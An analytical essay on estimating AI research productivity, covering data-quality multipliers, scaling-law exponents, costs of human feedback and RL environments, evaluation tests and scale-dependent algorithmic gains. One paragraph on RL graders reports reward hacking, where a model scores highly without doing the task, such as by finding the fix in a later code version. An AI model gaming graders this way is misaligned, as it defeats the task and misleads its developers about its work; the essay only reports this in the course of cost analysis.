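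When estimating research productivity, it is safest to score each corpus on several tests that its makers did not use to select the data, and to report the multiplier for each test separately. If the multiplier is 12× on exam questions and 3× on programming, the average depends entirely on the mix of tests.

### How data quality changes the curve

A multiplier measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP may also differ from the multiplier at the scale of leading models, about a million times larger. Researchers often describe the loss L of a model trained with compute C, split in the best way between model size and text, by

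$$L = K\,C^{-\gamma} + E$$

where K is a coefficient, γ is the exponent that sets how quickly loss falls, and E is the loss that no amount of compute removes. If a better corpus lowers K and leaves γ and E unchanged, it is worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. If it changes γ as well, the multiplier m becomes a function of C. With subscript 1 for the old corpus and 2 for the new one, and the same E for both,

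$$m = \left(\frac{K_1}{K_2}\right)^{1/\gamma_1} C^{\,(\gamma_2-\gamma_1)/\gamma_1}$$

Small differences in the exponent greatly change the gain from a new corpus as compute increases. If the old corpus has an exponent of 0.10 and the new one has 0.09, a 12× gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP shrinks to 3× at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the new exponent were 0.11, the gain would instead grow to 48×.

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured such changes in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They made 23 datasets, together called QualityPajama, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They filtered pages to make 14 of the datasets and had a language model rewrite pages to make the other nine. They then trained more than 2,000 models with between 100 million and 8 billion parameters on these datasets, and measured loss on about twenty kinds of text, including emails, court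 opinions and program code.

Both the coefficients and the exponents changed with the data. Across five filtered datasets whose curves Ardalani and colleagues compare, the exponent on compute ranged from 0.10 to 0.13, so differences like those in the invented example are realistic. The coefficients and exponents tended to rise together, meaning that datasets whose loss fell faster with scale often had higher loss at small scale. The curves crossed frequently, and the best dataset for a small run was often not the best for a large one. Ardalani and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies, which had found that changes in architecture mainly affect the coefficients. However, Gundlach and colleagues have since found architectural gains that grow with scale.

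The best ratio of training tokens to parameters also varied between datasets, by up to 182× at the compute of Llama 3.1's largest model. Comparing datasets at one fixed ratio could therefore put some of them at a disadvantage.

Their estimates of compute savings deserve more caution than the crossings. Removing exact duplicates left 83% of the text and, by their fitted curves, made training 100 times more efficient. They report that training on text with near-duplicates also removed needed ten times less compute than with exact deduplication alone, and 300 times less than with no deduplication. These three ratios can't all hold at the same compute budget, because 100 × 10 is 1,000, not 300. The largest runs used at most about 10²² FLOP, but the plots extend to 10³⁵. The fitted values of E for the five filtered datasets range from 0.05 to 0.50, which suggests that the data do not determine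 the curves well so far beyond the experiments.

The choice of test text mattered here too. When Ardalani and colleagues ranked the filtered datasets by the components of their scaling curves, the rankings on different test texts agreed only moderately, with average correlations between 0.32 and 0.46. Rankings of the rewritten datasets were more consistent, with most correlations above 0.75.

### Whether filtering still helps large models

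Small models have little capacity, so training on poor text badly hurts their performance. Patel and Han suspect that large models can learn what is useful from almost any text. If so, their 12× estimate would overstate the data gain at the frontier. Mohri and colleagues tested a strong version of this idea. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of it. They then trained models of increasing size on each, for increasing lengths of time.

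The unfiltered sample was the worst of the six with little compute but the best with enough, and a model with a billion parameters reached a lower loss on it than any model did on the filtered versions. With the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample showed no sign of catching up. Even text whose words the researchers had shuffled eventually helped a model with 330 million parameters, perhaps because the model could still learn which words occur together.

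The amount of training compute at which filtering stops helping rises steeply with the size of the collection. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that it would be about 10³⁰ FLOP for all 240 trillion tokens in their source corpus. They estimate that the largest current pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 2,000 times less, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used under 10²⁶. So filtering should still help today's developers, though probably with looser filters and a smaller benefit than in Patel and Han's runs. The forecast is based on samples of at most 10 billion tokens, and it predicts loss, so it may miss some of filtering's effect on benchmark scores.

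*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, however, reports no clear trend in how much text to keep as compute grows, after accounting for noise in benchmark scores. In *DataDecide* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) compared 25 corpora by training billion-parameter models on them and scoring the models on the ten OLMES tests. The corpora include rival collections, such as FineWeb-Edu, and several variants of the same collection, with code or Reddit posts removed. On two of the tests, MMLU and ARC Easy, runs with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute predicted the results well. Small experiments can therefore be a good guide to which corpus is better, but they are a weaker guide to how many times more compute the worse one would need to match the better one.

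Data quantity has the opposite effect. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText has 9 billion tokens, so the newer corpora would have gained no advantage from their size. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP at the same ratio needs 5.8 trillion tokens, and a developer with only OpenWebText would have to repeat it more than 600 times. Earlier work that Mohri and colleagues cite found diminishing returns after about four passes. At the frontier, the advantage of a modern corpus over OpenWebText could thus be far larger than 12× because of its size, not its filtering.

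### What small runs miss about recipes

Patel and Han themselves warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Many changes in recipes made it possible to use more compute, and an experiment with only small runs can't measure that benefit. Millidge makes the same case in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), which treats architecture research mainly as removing obstacles to larger runs.

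QK-norm is a good example. A language model calculates how much attention one token pays to another by multiplying two lists of numbers, adding up the results, and passing the total through an exponential function. In larger models the totals tend to vary more, and the exponential magnifies the differences until the numbers overflow or training becomes unstable. QK-norm rescales the two lists before the model multiplies them. According to Millidge, it hardly affects loss in small models but is vital for stable training of large ones. Its multiplier would be close to 1× at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but at 10²⁵ FLOP training without it might fail altogether, in which case no finite multiplier exists.

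This creates an error in the opposite direction from the usual one, making research look less productive than it was. When analysts subtract the growth of compute, they credit compute with the whole effect of a larger run, even if that run would have collapsed without a better recipe. I know of no standard way to divide the credit, because at that scale neither the compute nor the recipe is useful without the other.

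*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), a comparison of 64 training runs, reports smaller effects of the same kind. Allen-Zhu tested Canon layers, a component that adds little compute and lets each token draw directly on the three before it. In models with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the benefit could not be distinguished from noise. At 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the model with Canon layers (and a related change to how it encodes position) reached the ordinary model's best MMLU score with about 30% fewer tokens, a multiplier of roughly 1.4×. Even the smaller setting used nearly 80 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs.

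Some features of Patel and Han's design also bias the comparison against recipes. They used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, for every year, so their results exclude improvements in tokenizers. They tuned each combination only lightly, which can make a recipe look worse if its best settings differ from the ones they chose. They also left out synthetic text and text written by paid experts, which are among the data improvements Millidge had in mind.

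### Filtering and rewriting at larger scale

Several groups report data gains of similar size in larger models, but most of them have a commercial interest in the result. The essay *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* cites an eightfold gain in token efficiency for FineWeb-Edu and 7.7× faster training for BeyondWeb, a corpus of web pages that language models have rewritten. FineWeb-Edu comes from Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, and BeyondWeb comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation. Both companies benefit from a large multiplier and could choose the baseline corpus it was measured against, though this doesn't make the figures wrong.

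Nvidia reports that models trained on its own Nemotron-CC corpus scored 3 points higher than models trained on DCLM and 7 points higher than models trained on FineWeb-Edu. Allen-Zhu cites these results, which come from 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. Each run used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, nearly 5,000 times Patel and Han's largest budget, so the choice of corpus still mattered well above the scale they tested.

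Allen-Zhu's runs are a less biased check. A model with Canon layers, trained on Nemotron-CC, matched Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size with a fifteenth of the training tokens. If Canon layers cut the tokens needed by 30%, as they did on MMLU, a factor of about ten remains to be explained. Better data probably explains much of it. Some must come from careful tuning, and some from the diminishing returns that Meta accepted when it trained a small model on so much text.

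Generating part of Nemotron-CC and all of BeyondWeb's rewritten text took compute that the student's training run doesn't include. Suppose a developer rewrites an entire corpus with a model as large as the one it will train. Reading the original takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and writing a version of equal length takes another 2, compared with 6 for training on the result. Rewriting then adds two-thirds to the compute needed to train the first model, and a 7.7× gain shrinks to 4.6×. If the developer trains ten such models on the same text, the gain is 7.2×.

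Following the advice in the essay's title would make this omission much worse. Suppose a developer with 100 units of compute spends 80 on data, and the data makes training eight times as efficient. Training with the remaining 20 units is then equivalent to training with 160 units without the data, so the true gain on the first model is 1.6×. An analyst who saw only the training run would report 8×. The essay correctly answers that a good dataset remains useful for years while a model is soon obsolete, but the 80 units spent on data then have to be divided among the models that use it.

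### Applying the division to a residual

An analyst could use Patel and Han's result in two ways to remove data from a benchmark-based residual of 6× a year. Dividing the residual by their yearly data gain of 1.38× leaves about 4.3×, while assigning 72% of the residual's logarithm to data leaves about 1.7×.

The large difference comes from what each method assumes about gains outside the experiment. Recipes and corpora together improved by 1.57× a year in Patel and Han's runs, far less than 6×. The remaining gains include post-training, distillation and improvements that appear only at scale. Applying the 72% share assumes that data accounts for the same proportion of these gains. Dividing by 1.38× assumes that data accounts for none of them, and that leading companies' private corpora improved at the same rate as public ones. Millidge's argument suggests that data contributes more than 1.38×,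 since so much of the new data targets specific skills. Dividing by 1.38× is better treated as a correction for one measured component, and applying the 72% share as a rough indication of how far the estimate could fall.

Neither figure yet measures research productivity. Most of the improvement from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb came from better extraction, deduplication and filtering, which count as productivity by the criterion given earlier. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many such improvements by training on different corpora and comparing the results, which is ordinary experimental research. The public corpora in this experiment contain almost no data that a company would have to buy or newly generate, so the results don't show how much to subtract for such data.

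## Counting human feedback, expert-written tasks and evaluation tools

The corpora in Patel and Han's experiment contain almost nothing that a developer would have to commission, but post-training depends heavily on commissioned work. People rank a model's answers, write worked solutions for it to imitate, and build tasks for reinforcement learning (RL). They also build the tests researchers use to decide which training changes to keep. Developers pay for this work repeatedly, and very little of it shows up in a FLOP count.

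### How human work reaches the model

To teach a chatbot which answers people prefer, a company has raters compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The company then uses RL to make the chatbot give answers that the reward model scores highly. If a rater who earns $30 an hour spends five minutes on a pair of 500-token answers, the comparison costs $2.50. Training a reward model with 100 billion parameters on those 1,000 tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which an H100 can do in about two seconds for roughly a tenth of a cent.

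Experts also write complete solutions, and the developer trains the model on them as it would on any other text. In October 2026 recruiters were offering condensed matter physicists $170 an hour for such work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg. At that rate, a physicist who takes two hours to write a 2,000-token solution would earn $340. The 6ND rule assigns that solution the same training compute as 2,000 tokens of forum posts.

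RL tasks take more work to build. For an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and the start-ups that supply them. They describe an RL environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. It might be a working copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task adds a prompt, such as a request for a table of revenue by region, and a grader that checks the result against a reference solution.

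In pretraining, a model gets a training signal at every token. In RL on tasks that a machine can check, it may have to produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets a signal of whether it succeeded, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out. How much the model learns from that computation depends on the task. Common RL algorithms compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if all of them fail or all of them succeed.

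Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each task. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 73% of the tasks will produce at least one success to compare with the failures. If the chance is 0.1%, only 6% will. If the attempts are equally long, both sets of tasks use the same number of FLOP, but the first gives the model about twelve times as many useful comparisons. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, and one suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

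The grader matters at least as much. The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by finding the solution in a later version of the code it is supposed to fix. Fixing these loopholes takes many rounds of human checking. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on Kaplan's December post, says that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and that there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. Training on a flawed environment uses as much compute as training on a sound one.

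Developers usually combine several kinds of feedback. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its model MAI-Thinking-1 on task-specific feedback, tool use in environments, and signals about human preferences and safety. Its RL runs lasted thousands of steps. An outsider who knew the exact compute for those runs would still not know how many tasks people had written for them or how good the graders were.

### Tests that decide which changes to keep

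Evaluation tools can improve a model even if it is never trained on their contents. Researchers try many changes to a training method and keep those that score well on the company's tests. If the tests are poor, researchers often keep the wrong changes.

Suppose a team tries n changes whose true effects on efficiency follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. It keeps the change with the best test score. If ρ is the correlation between test scores and true effects, the expected gain is

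$$\text{gain} = \rho \times \sigma \times m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the average value of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.5 for 100 draws. With σ at 2% and ρ at 0.4, the team gains about 2% from each round of 100 changes. With a better test that raises ρ to 0.8, it gains 4%. Over 50 rounds, those gains compound to about 2.7× and 7×. The number of researchers and experiments is the same in both cases, so an analyst who ignored the test would credit the researchers with the whole difference.

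Good tests take a lot of specialist work. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, worked with 14 data companies to make the 206 tasks in its GDPx benchmark (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of professional tax work, has 50 environments and 1,789 files, or about 36 per environment. Both benchmarks are public, and companies' internal tests may be cheaper or much more elaborate.

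Companies seem to buy far fewer environments for testing than for training. An employee of one start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as requests for testing ones. If the prices are similar, testing accounts for 5% to 9% of spending on environments. But a test can influence every later model, so this share may greatly understate its effect.

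By the criteria given earlier, a reusable method for making tests is a gain in productivity. The test questions are an input, because researchers need harder ones as models improve. Their cost belongs in the research account, along with the cost of experiments, because researchers use one test to compare many training methods. If the company later trains a model on the same questions, their cost should move to that model's account or be split between the two accounts.

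### Models with equal pretraining loss

Kaplan's December post gives some idea of how much post-training can add. It compares pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) report the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
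|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

Each company measures loss on its own text, so the losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are not comparable. Anthropic's scores are also on a different scale from Epoch AI's public ones. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and there is little overlap with the public data.

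OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. At the rate of about 13.6 points a year that Anthropic fitted to its own leading models, a 22-point gain would take about 19 months. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o's base model, which is probably why the losses are so close. SemiAnalysis attributes 18 months of OpenAI's gains to post-training and more RL compute alone.

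An analyst who counted only pretraining compute would attribute the whole 22-point gain to the residual. Counting the RL compute as well might explain little of it. Epoch AI's assumed range for OpenAI's o-series, mentioned earlier, implies that RL raised total compute by at most 30%. On the average slope in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 30% more compute corresponds to about a month of progress at the frontier. If Epoch AI's range is right, most of the gain came from whatever made the RL compute so much more effective than ordinary pretraining compute.

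Human work is only one possible explanation for the gap between GPT-4o and o3, which combines the effects of RL compute, expert-written tasks, environments and graders, new training methods, and the longer reasoning o3 does before it answers. That reasoning takes extra compute every time someone uses the model, and training compute doesn't include it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reasonably credits RL with much of the gain, but RL itself combines several of these factors.

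The 22 points are therefore a rough ceiling on what additional human work contributed between the two models, assuming that nothing else made o3 worse. The total contribution of human work could be larger, because GPT-4o's score of 127 already includes the benefit of people ranking answers and writing examples. The 22 points also can't be divided neatly between human work and compute, because good tasks and the compute to train on them achieve little or nothing without each other.

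Models with equal loss may also differ in pretraining. OpenAI measures loss on its own codebase, so two models with the same loss on that text could differ in their knowledge of medicine or law. This matters more for the three Sonnets, whose scores rose by 10 points, than for o1 and o3 if those two share a base model with GPT-4o.

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. It still scored 10 points above GPT-4o, so better pretraining helped. OpenAI's loss was falling by about 0.022 a year before 2026, and at that rate the difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 represents about 15 months of progress. OpenAI could presumably have raised GPT-4.5's score further by giving it as much RL as o3.

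In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the OpenAI article Kaplan was answering, Pachocki (2026) argues that other techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. On this view, o3's tasks and graders brought out abilities that GPT-4o's base model already had in some form. Even if this is true, a large input could remain uncounted, because someone had to build the tasks. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki also acknowledges that loss does not capture advances outside pretraining.

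### What companies spend

AI companies don't publish their spending on human data, so most of the evidence comes from their suppliers. Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. Reuters put the 2024 revenue of Surge AI, a rival of Scale AI, at more than $1 billion.

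The newest detailed figures are for Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train and test models. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. These numbers come from a financial document that The Information obtained, as reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). By June, Mercor's monthly revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year.

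In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. The six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). The $500 million covers much more than RL environments, for which the reports give no separate figure.

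Adding these amounts together would count some of the money twice, because a laboratory's budget becomes a supplier's revenue. The total would also leave out work that AI companies do themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. When a company moves task-writing from a supplier to its own staff, suppliers' revenue falls even if the company gets as many tasks as before. Anthropic's proposed public measures of AI development would not count this in-house work either, because they cover research done by AI, the oversight of AI agents, and the allocation of compute.

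### Whether human data costs more than compute

Zhu and Kang estimate that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024. They added up the revenue of the main labelling companies and compared it with the compute cost of training six leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The compute figure covers only the final training runs and, as they note, excludes earlier experiments and the cost of building data centres.

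This comparison includes nearly all of the labelling industry's sales but only a small part of AI companies' compute spending. The sales include data for experiments and for models other than the six, and may include work for customers who don't build language models. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs made up 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. If that share held for all the developers, human data would have cost about 0.3 times as much as their research and development compute.

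Compute spending looks even larger when compared with spending on RL environments. OpenAI's research and development compute for 2026 was projected at around $19 billion, and the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on environments is about 5% of that. Although these figures are for different companies, Barber and Denain expect compute spending to far exceed environment spending even after allowing for Anthropic's smaller size.

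A single RL task allows a more direct comparison of spending on people and compute. Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees who gave a price per task put it between $200 and $2,000, with $20,000 possible for unusually complex software tasks. Mechanize, which builds RL environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute to train on each task. For tasks priced between $200 and $2,000, people therefore account for 8% to 45% of the combined cost. Their share is smaller if the developer uses the task for several models.

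Zhu and Kang also give two examples in which human data appears to cost much more than compute. MiniMax trained its M1 model with RL on about 140,000 examples, using roughly $500,000 of compute. At $100 each, the examples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. But the $100 is an assumption about what people would have charged, and MiniMax may have obtained many of the examples in other ways. The compute figure also excludes pretraining the underlying model. SkyRL-SQL, a small project, used $360 of compute and 600 examples, which would have cost $60,000 at the same assumed price.

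Even if human data did cost more than compute, the residual would depend on how fast the amount of human data grew. Zhu and Kang estimate that labelling costs rose 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs rose 1.3-fold. Total spending on labelling can't have grown that much. If the industry's sales were $3 billion in 2024, an 88-fold rise would mean sales of only $34 million in 2023, which is implausible when Scale AI alone sold $870 million in 2024. Zhu and Kang attribute the figure largely to Mercor, whose annualized revenue reportedly grew from $1 million to $100 million. That 100-fold increase adds only $99 million to the industry's total, so the 88-fold figure looks more like an average of companies' growth rates.

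Using 88× as the growth of an input would give absurd results. With the weight of 0.5 from the first section's example, the correction would be 88^0.5, or 9.4×, which is larger than the whole measured residual of 6×. Scale AI's forecast implies growth of about 2.3× in a year, which is more believable for the industry, although it comes from one company and describes revenue, not data.

### From spending to usable tasks

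Wages are the most obvious reason spending and quantity can diverge. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), in *Sweatshop data is over*, recall that simple labelling used to be enough for AI companies, often done by workers earning a few dollars an hour. They argue that newer models need environments built by full-time specialists. They run Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but advertised pay supports part of it. PYMNTS reports rates of up to $120 an hour for software engineers and $400 for lawyers, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups paying professionals to teach their jobs to models.

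The type of work has changed as well. A Scale AI executive told Kantrowitz (2026) in February that more than half of the company's training work now involves RL. A dollar therefore bought very different things in 2023 and 2026.

Contract terms can change the price without changing the task. Two founders told Barber and Denain that a buyer pays four to five times as much for exclusive use. A company that switched to exclusive contracts could spend four times as much for the same number of tasks. Suppliers' profits matter too, though less. Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, so the amount left from each dollar of revenue for direct costs, mostly pay, fell from about 73 cents to 67.

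The invented example below shows how the amount of useful material can grow more slowly than spending. In the second year, the company needs more specialized experts but gets better at quality control.

| | First year | Second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on new tasks | $100 million | $300 million | 3× |
| Average price per task | $500 | $1,250 | 2.5× |
| Tasks bought | 200,000 | 240,000 | 1.2× |
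| Share that pass quality checks | 50% | 75% | 1.5× |
| New usable tasks | 100,000 | 180,000 | 1.8× |
| Older tasks that are still hard enough | 50,000 | 60,000 | 1.2× |
| All usable tasks | 150,000 | 240,000 | 1.6× |

If the measured residual is 6× and tasks have a weight of 0.5 relative to compute, correcting for spending gives a residual of 6 ÷ 3^0.5, or about 3.5×. This subtracts too much, since correcting for the number of usable tasks gives 6 ÷ 1.6^0.5, or about 4.7×. Part of the growth in usable tasks also came from better quality control, and if the company can reuse that process cheaply, this part should count as productivity. Without the better quality control, usable tasks would have grown to only 180,000, and the corrected residual would be about 5.5×.

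However, a plain count of tasks treats a $500 task and a $1,250 task as equal. Jorgenson and Griliches weighted hours of labour by wages because better-paid workers usually produced more, and the same may be true of tasks. If the more expensive tasks each teach the model 2.5 times as much, spending measures the input better than the count does. Ideally, an analyst would divide spending growth by the growth in price of the same kind of task. Prices alone don't show how much a task teaches, but a direct test would be to train the same model on each year's tasks with equal compute and compare the results on tests that resemble neither set.

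The number of tasks can grow faster than spending because many tasks can share one environment. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product like the messaging program Slack, and one such copy can support hundreds of tasks. Suppose a company pays $300,000 for a copy and $1,000 for each task. It would spend $350,000 in total for 50 tasks and $800,000 for 500, so it would get ten times as many tasks for about 2.3 times the spending. The next model can also reuse the tasks without extra human work if they are still difficult enough.

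Cheap environments may not save money. Simple copies of websites cost about $20,000, but one researcher complained that many companies use AI to quickly produce buggy copies that are useless for training. If a developer spends $2,400 on compute for each task, a bad $200 task wastes more money on compute than it saved on labor.

### Whether better environments are already part of the trend

*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that replacing poor RL environments with good ones is unlikely to cause the sharp speedup in AI progress that some people expected. The essay predicts that better environments will drive much of the next year or two of progress, but argues that they probably drove much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025 too. The trend is the sum of many hard-won improvements, each of which looks exceptional to the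 people working on it, and progress would have been slower without these improvements.

This is a good objection to adding a separate boost for better environments to a forecast that extends the existing trend, but it doesn't reduce the correction to the residual. If environments contributed to past progress, the measured residual already includes their contribution, and any part that came from buying more human work has to be subtracted before the remainder can measure research productivity. A forecaster also has to ask whether spending on environments can keep growing as fast as it did.

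Another argument from Redwood Research does reduce the correction. Companies learn how to make better environments for the same money, and the essay suggests that this may matter more than higher spending. Workers may also produce related tasks in batches by changing the details of one design. Under Greenblatt's distinction, explained earlier, these improvements would count as research. The essay adds that knowledge about making data is less likely than other algorithmic progress to remain useful for models several years later, so some of it may have to be developed again.

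Barber and Denain's interviews partly support this. One founder said that finding experts was not very hard, but managing them and checking their work was. If a company invents a reliable way to check tasks, it can apply that method to thousands of them, which is a productivity gain. But several interviewees described quality control as slow manual work that involves looking for loopholes in each grader and making sure contractors aren't submitting answers from a language model. In that case, more tasks require more hours of checking, which count as an input.

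AI may take over much of the work of building environments, in which case compute would replace part of the human input. In 2025 Redwood Research thought models would struggle to build good environments mostly on their own, but guessed that they might manage it in about three years and would substantially help human builders before then. Greenblatt's view that models have become good at producing training tasks suggests that this forecast was too cautious, at least for simpler tasks.

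Redwood Research's figures also show that a large budget might represent little human work. With $1 billion, a company could buy 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. The essay considers it reasonable for an environment and the compute to train on it to have costs of a similar order of magnitude, and guesses that this compute costs $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task. Mechanize later put the figure at $2,400, which would justify spending more on each environment.

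Greenblatt's estimate that a cap on human-data spending would slow progress by less than 25% may imply a sizeable correction to the residual, because the cap would leave the growth of compute unchanged and the whole slowdown would fall on the residual. In the example used throughout, effective compute grows 24× a year and training compute grows 4×, which leaves a residual of 6×. A 25% slowdown in logarithms, the upper limit of Greenblatt's estimate, would reduce effective compute growth to about 10.8× and the residual to about 2.7×. With a 10% slowdown, effective compute would grow about 17.5×, and the residual would be about 4.4×.

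## Checking whether the compute curve is wrong rather than an input missing

An analyst can include every input and still credit research with too much progress, because the slope of capability on compute depends on the training method. If a new method gains more from each increase in compute than the old one did, an analyst who keeps using the old slope attributes too little progress to compute and leaves too much in the residual, which is credited to research.

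### Two lines with different slopes

Suppose a model's capability score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in training compute. Researchers then find a method that raises this gain to 12 points. Models trained with either method score 50 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method's score | New method's score | Compute the old method needs to match the new one | Compute multiplier |
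|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 50 | 50 | 10²⁰ | 1× |
| 10²² | 70 | 74 | 2.5 × 10²² | 2.5× |
| 10²⁴ | 90 | 98 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3× |
| 10²⁵ | 100 | 110 | 10²⁶ | 10× |

If a company adopts the new method at 10²² FLOP and trains at 10²⁵ FLOP three years later, the measured efficiency gain from the method grows from 2.5× to 10×. That looks like algorithmic progress of about 1.6× a year, although nobody discovered anything in that time. The gain depends on scale, as does the gain from a corpus that changes the exponent of the loss curve.

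With $b_{old}$ and $b_{new}$ for the two slopes, the false part of the residual is

$$\Delta\log R_{\text{false}} = \left(\frac{b_{new}}{b_{old}} - 1\right)\Delta\log C$$

This has the same form as the correction for an omitted input, except that the input is compute itself. In the example the slope is 1.2 times as steep, so if compute grows 4.2× a year, the false part of the residual is 4.2^0.2, or about 1.33× a year.

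### The Transformer and its predecessor

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for differences in slope like this one. They wanted to know which inventions could explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers take a working model, put back one older component and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. In a model with 3.6 million parameters, most components made little difference, and none changed the compute needed by as much as 4×. A newer way of encoding each token's position reduced it by 1.44×, and a newer activation function by 1.17×. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed it by less than 1.05×.

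The gains also overlapped. Four changes whose separate gains multiply to 3.55× gave only 1.33× together. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. Replacing one component at a time therefore exaggerates how much each contributed, and an analyst who multiplies the published gains of individual methods will overstate their combined gain.

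They then trained Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) at a range of sizes. The LSTM reads text one token at a time and was a leading design before the Transformer appeared in 2017. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A Transformer with several 2017-era components put back had almost the same slope as a modern one, which suggests that later changes to those components gave about the same benefit at every scale tested.

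The other scale-dependent gain came from a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and other researchers advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow in proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this change without new training runs.

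Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier in 2023, and got gains of 725× from the Transformer, 3.7× from the Chinchilla rule and 2.6× from all the changes whose benefit did not depend on scale. The total is about 6,930×, or 2.23× a year. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose benefits do depend on scale, make up 89% of the total in logarithms, the measure the researchers specify in their conference abstract. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, they could account for only about 60×, even after adding other researchers' estimates for better datasets, tokenizers and mixtures of experts.

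In a revised version from November 2026, the Transformer's advantage is 7.9× at the smaller scale and 29× at the larger, and the extrapolated total falls to 3,360×. The scale-dependent share is almost unchanged at 88%.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the original figures to show how much growing compute mattered. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency relative to the LSTM rose 21,400× as compute grew, but it would have risen only 155× if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of the 155× came from the switch to the Transformer, so later improvements at fixed compute were much slower than the 13-month doubling time suggests.

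### Why the unexplained gap does not measure data

The original total leaves a factor of 3.18 between 6,930× and 22,000×. Replying to a reader who had attributed this gap to better data, a coauthor said the paper doesn't claim that data must fill it, or that data explains improvements in capability more broadly.

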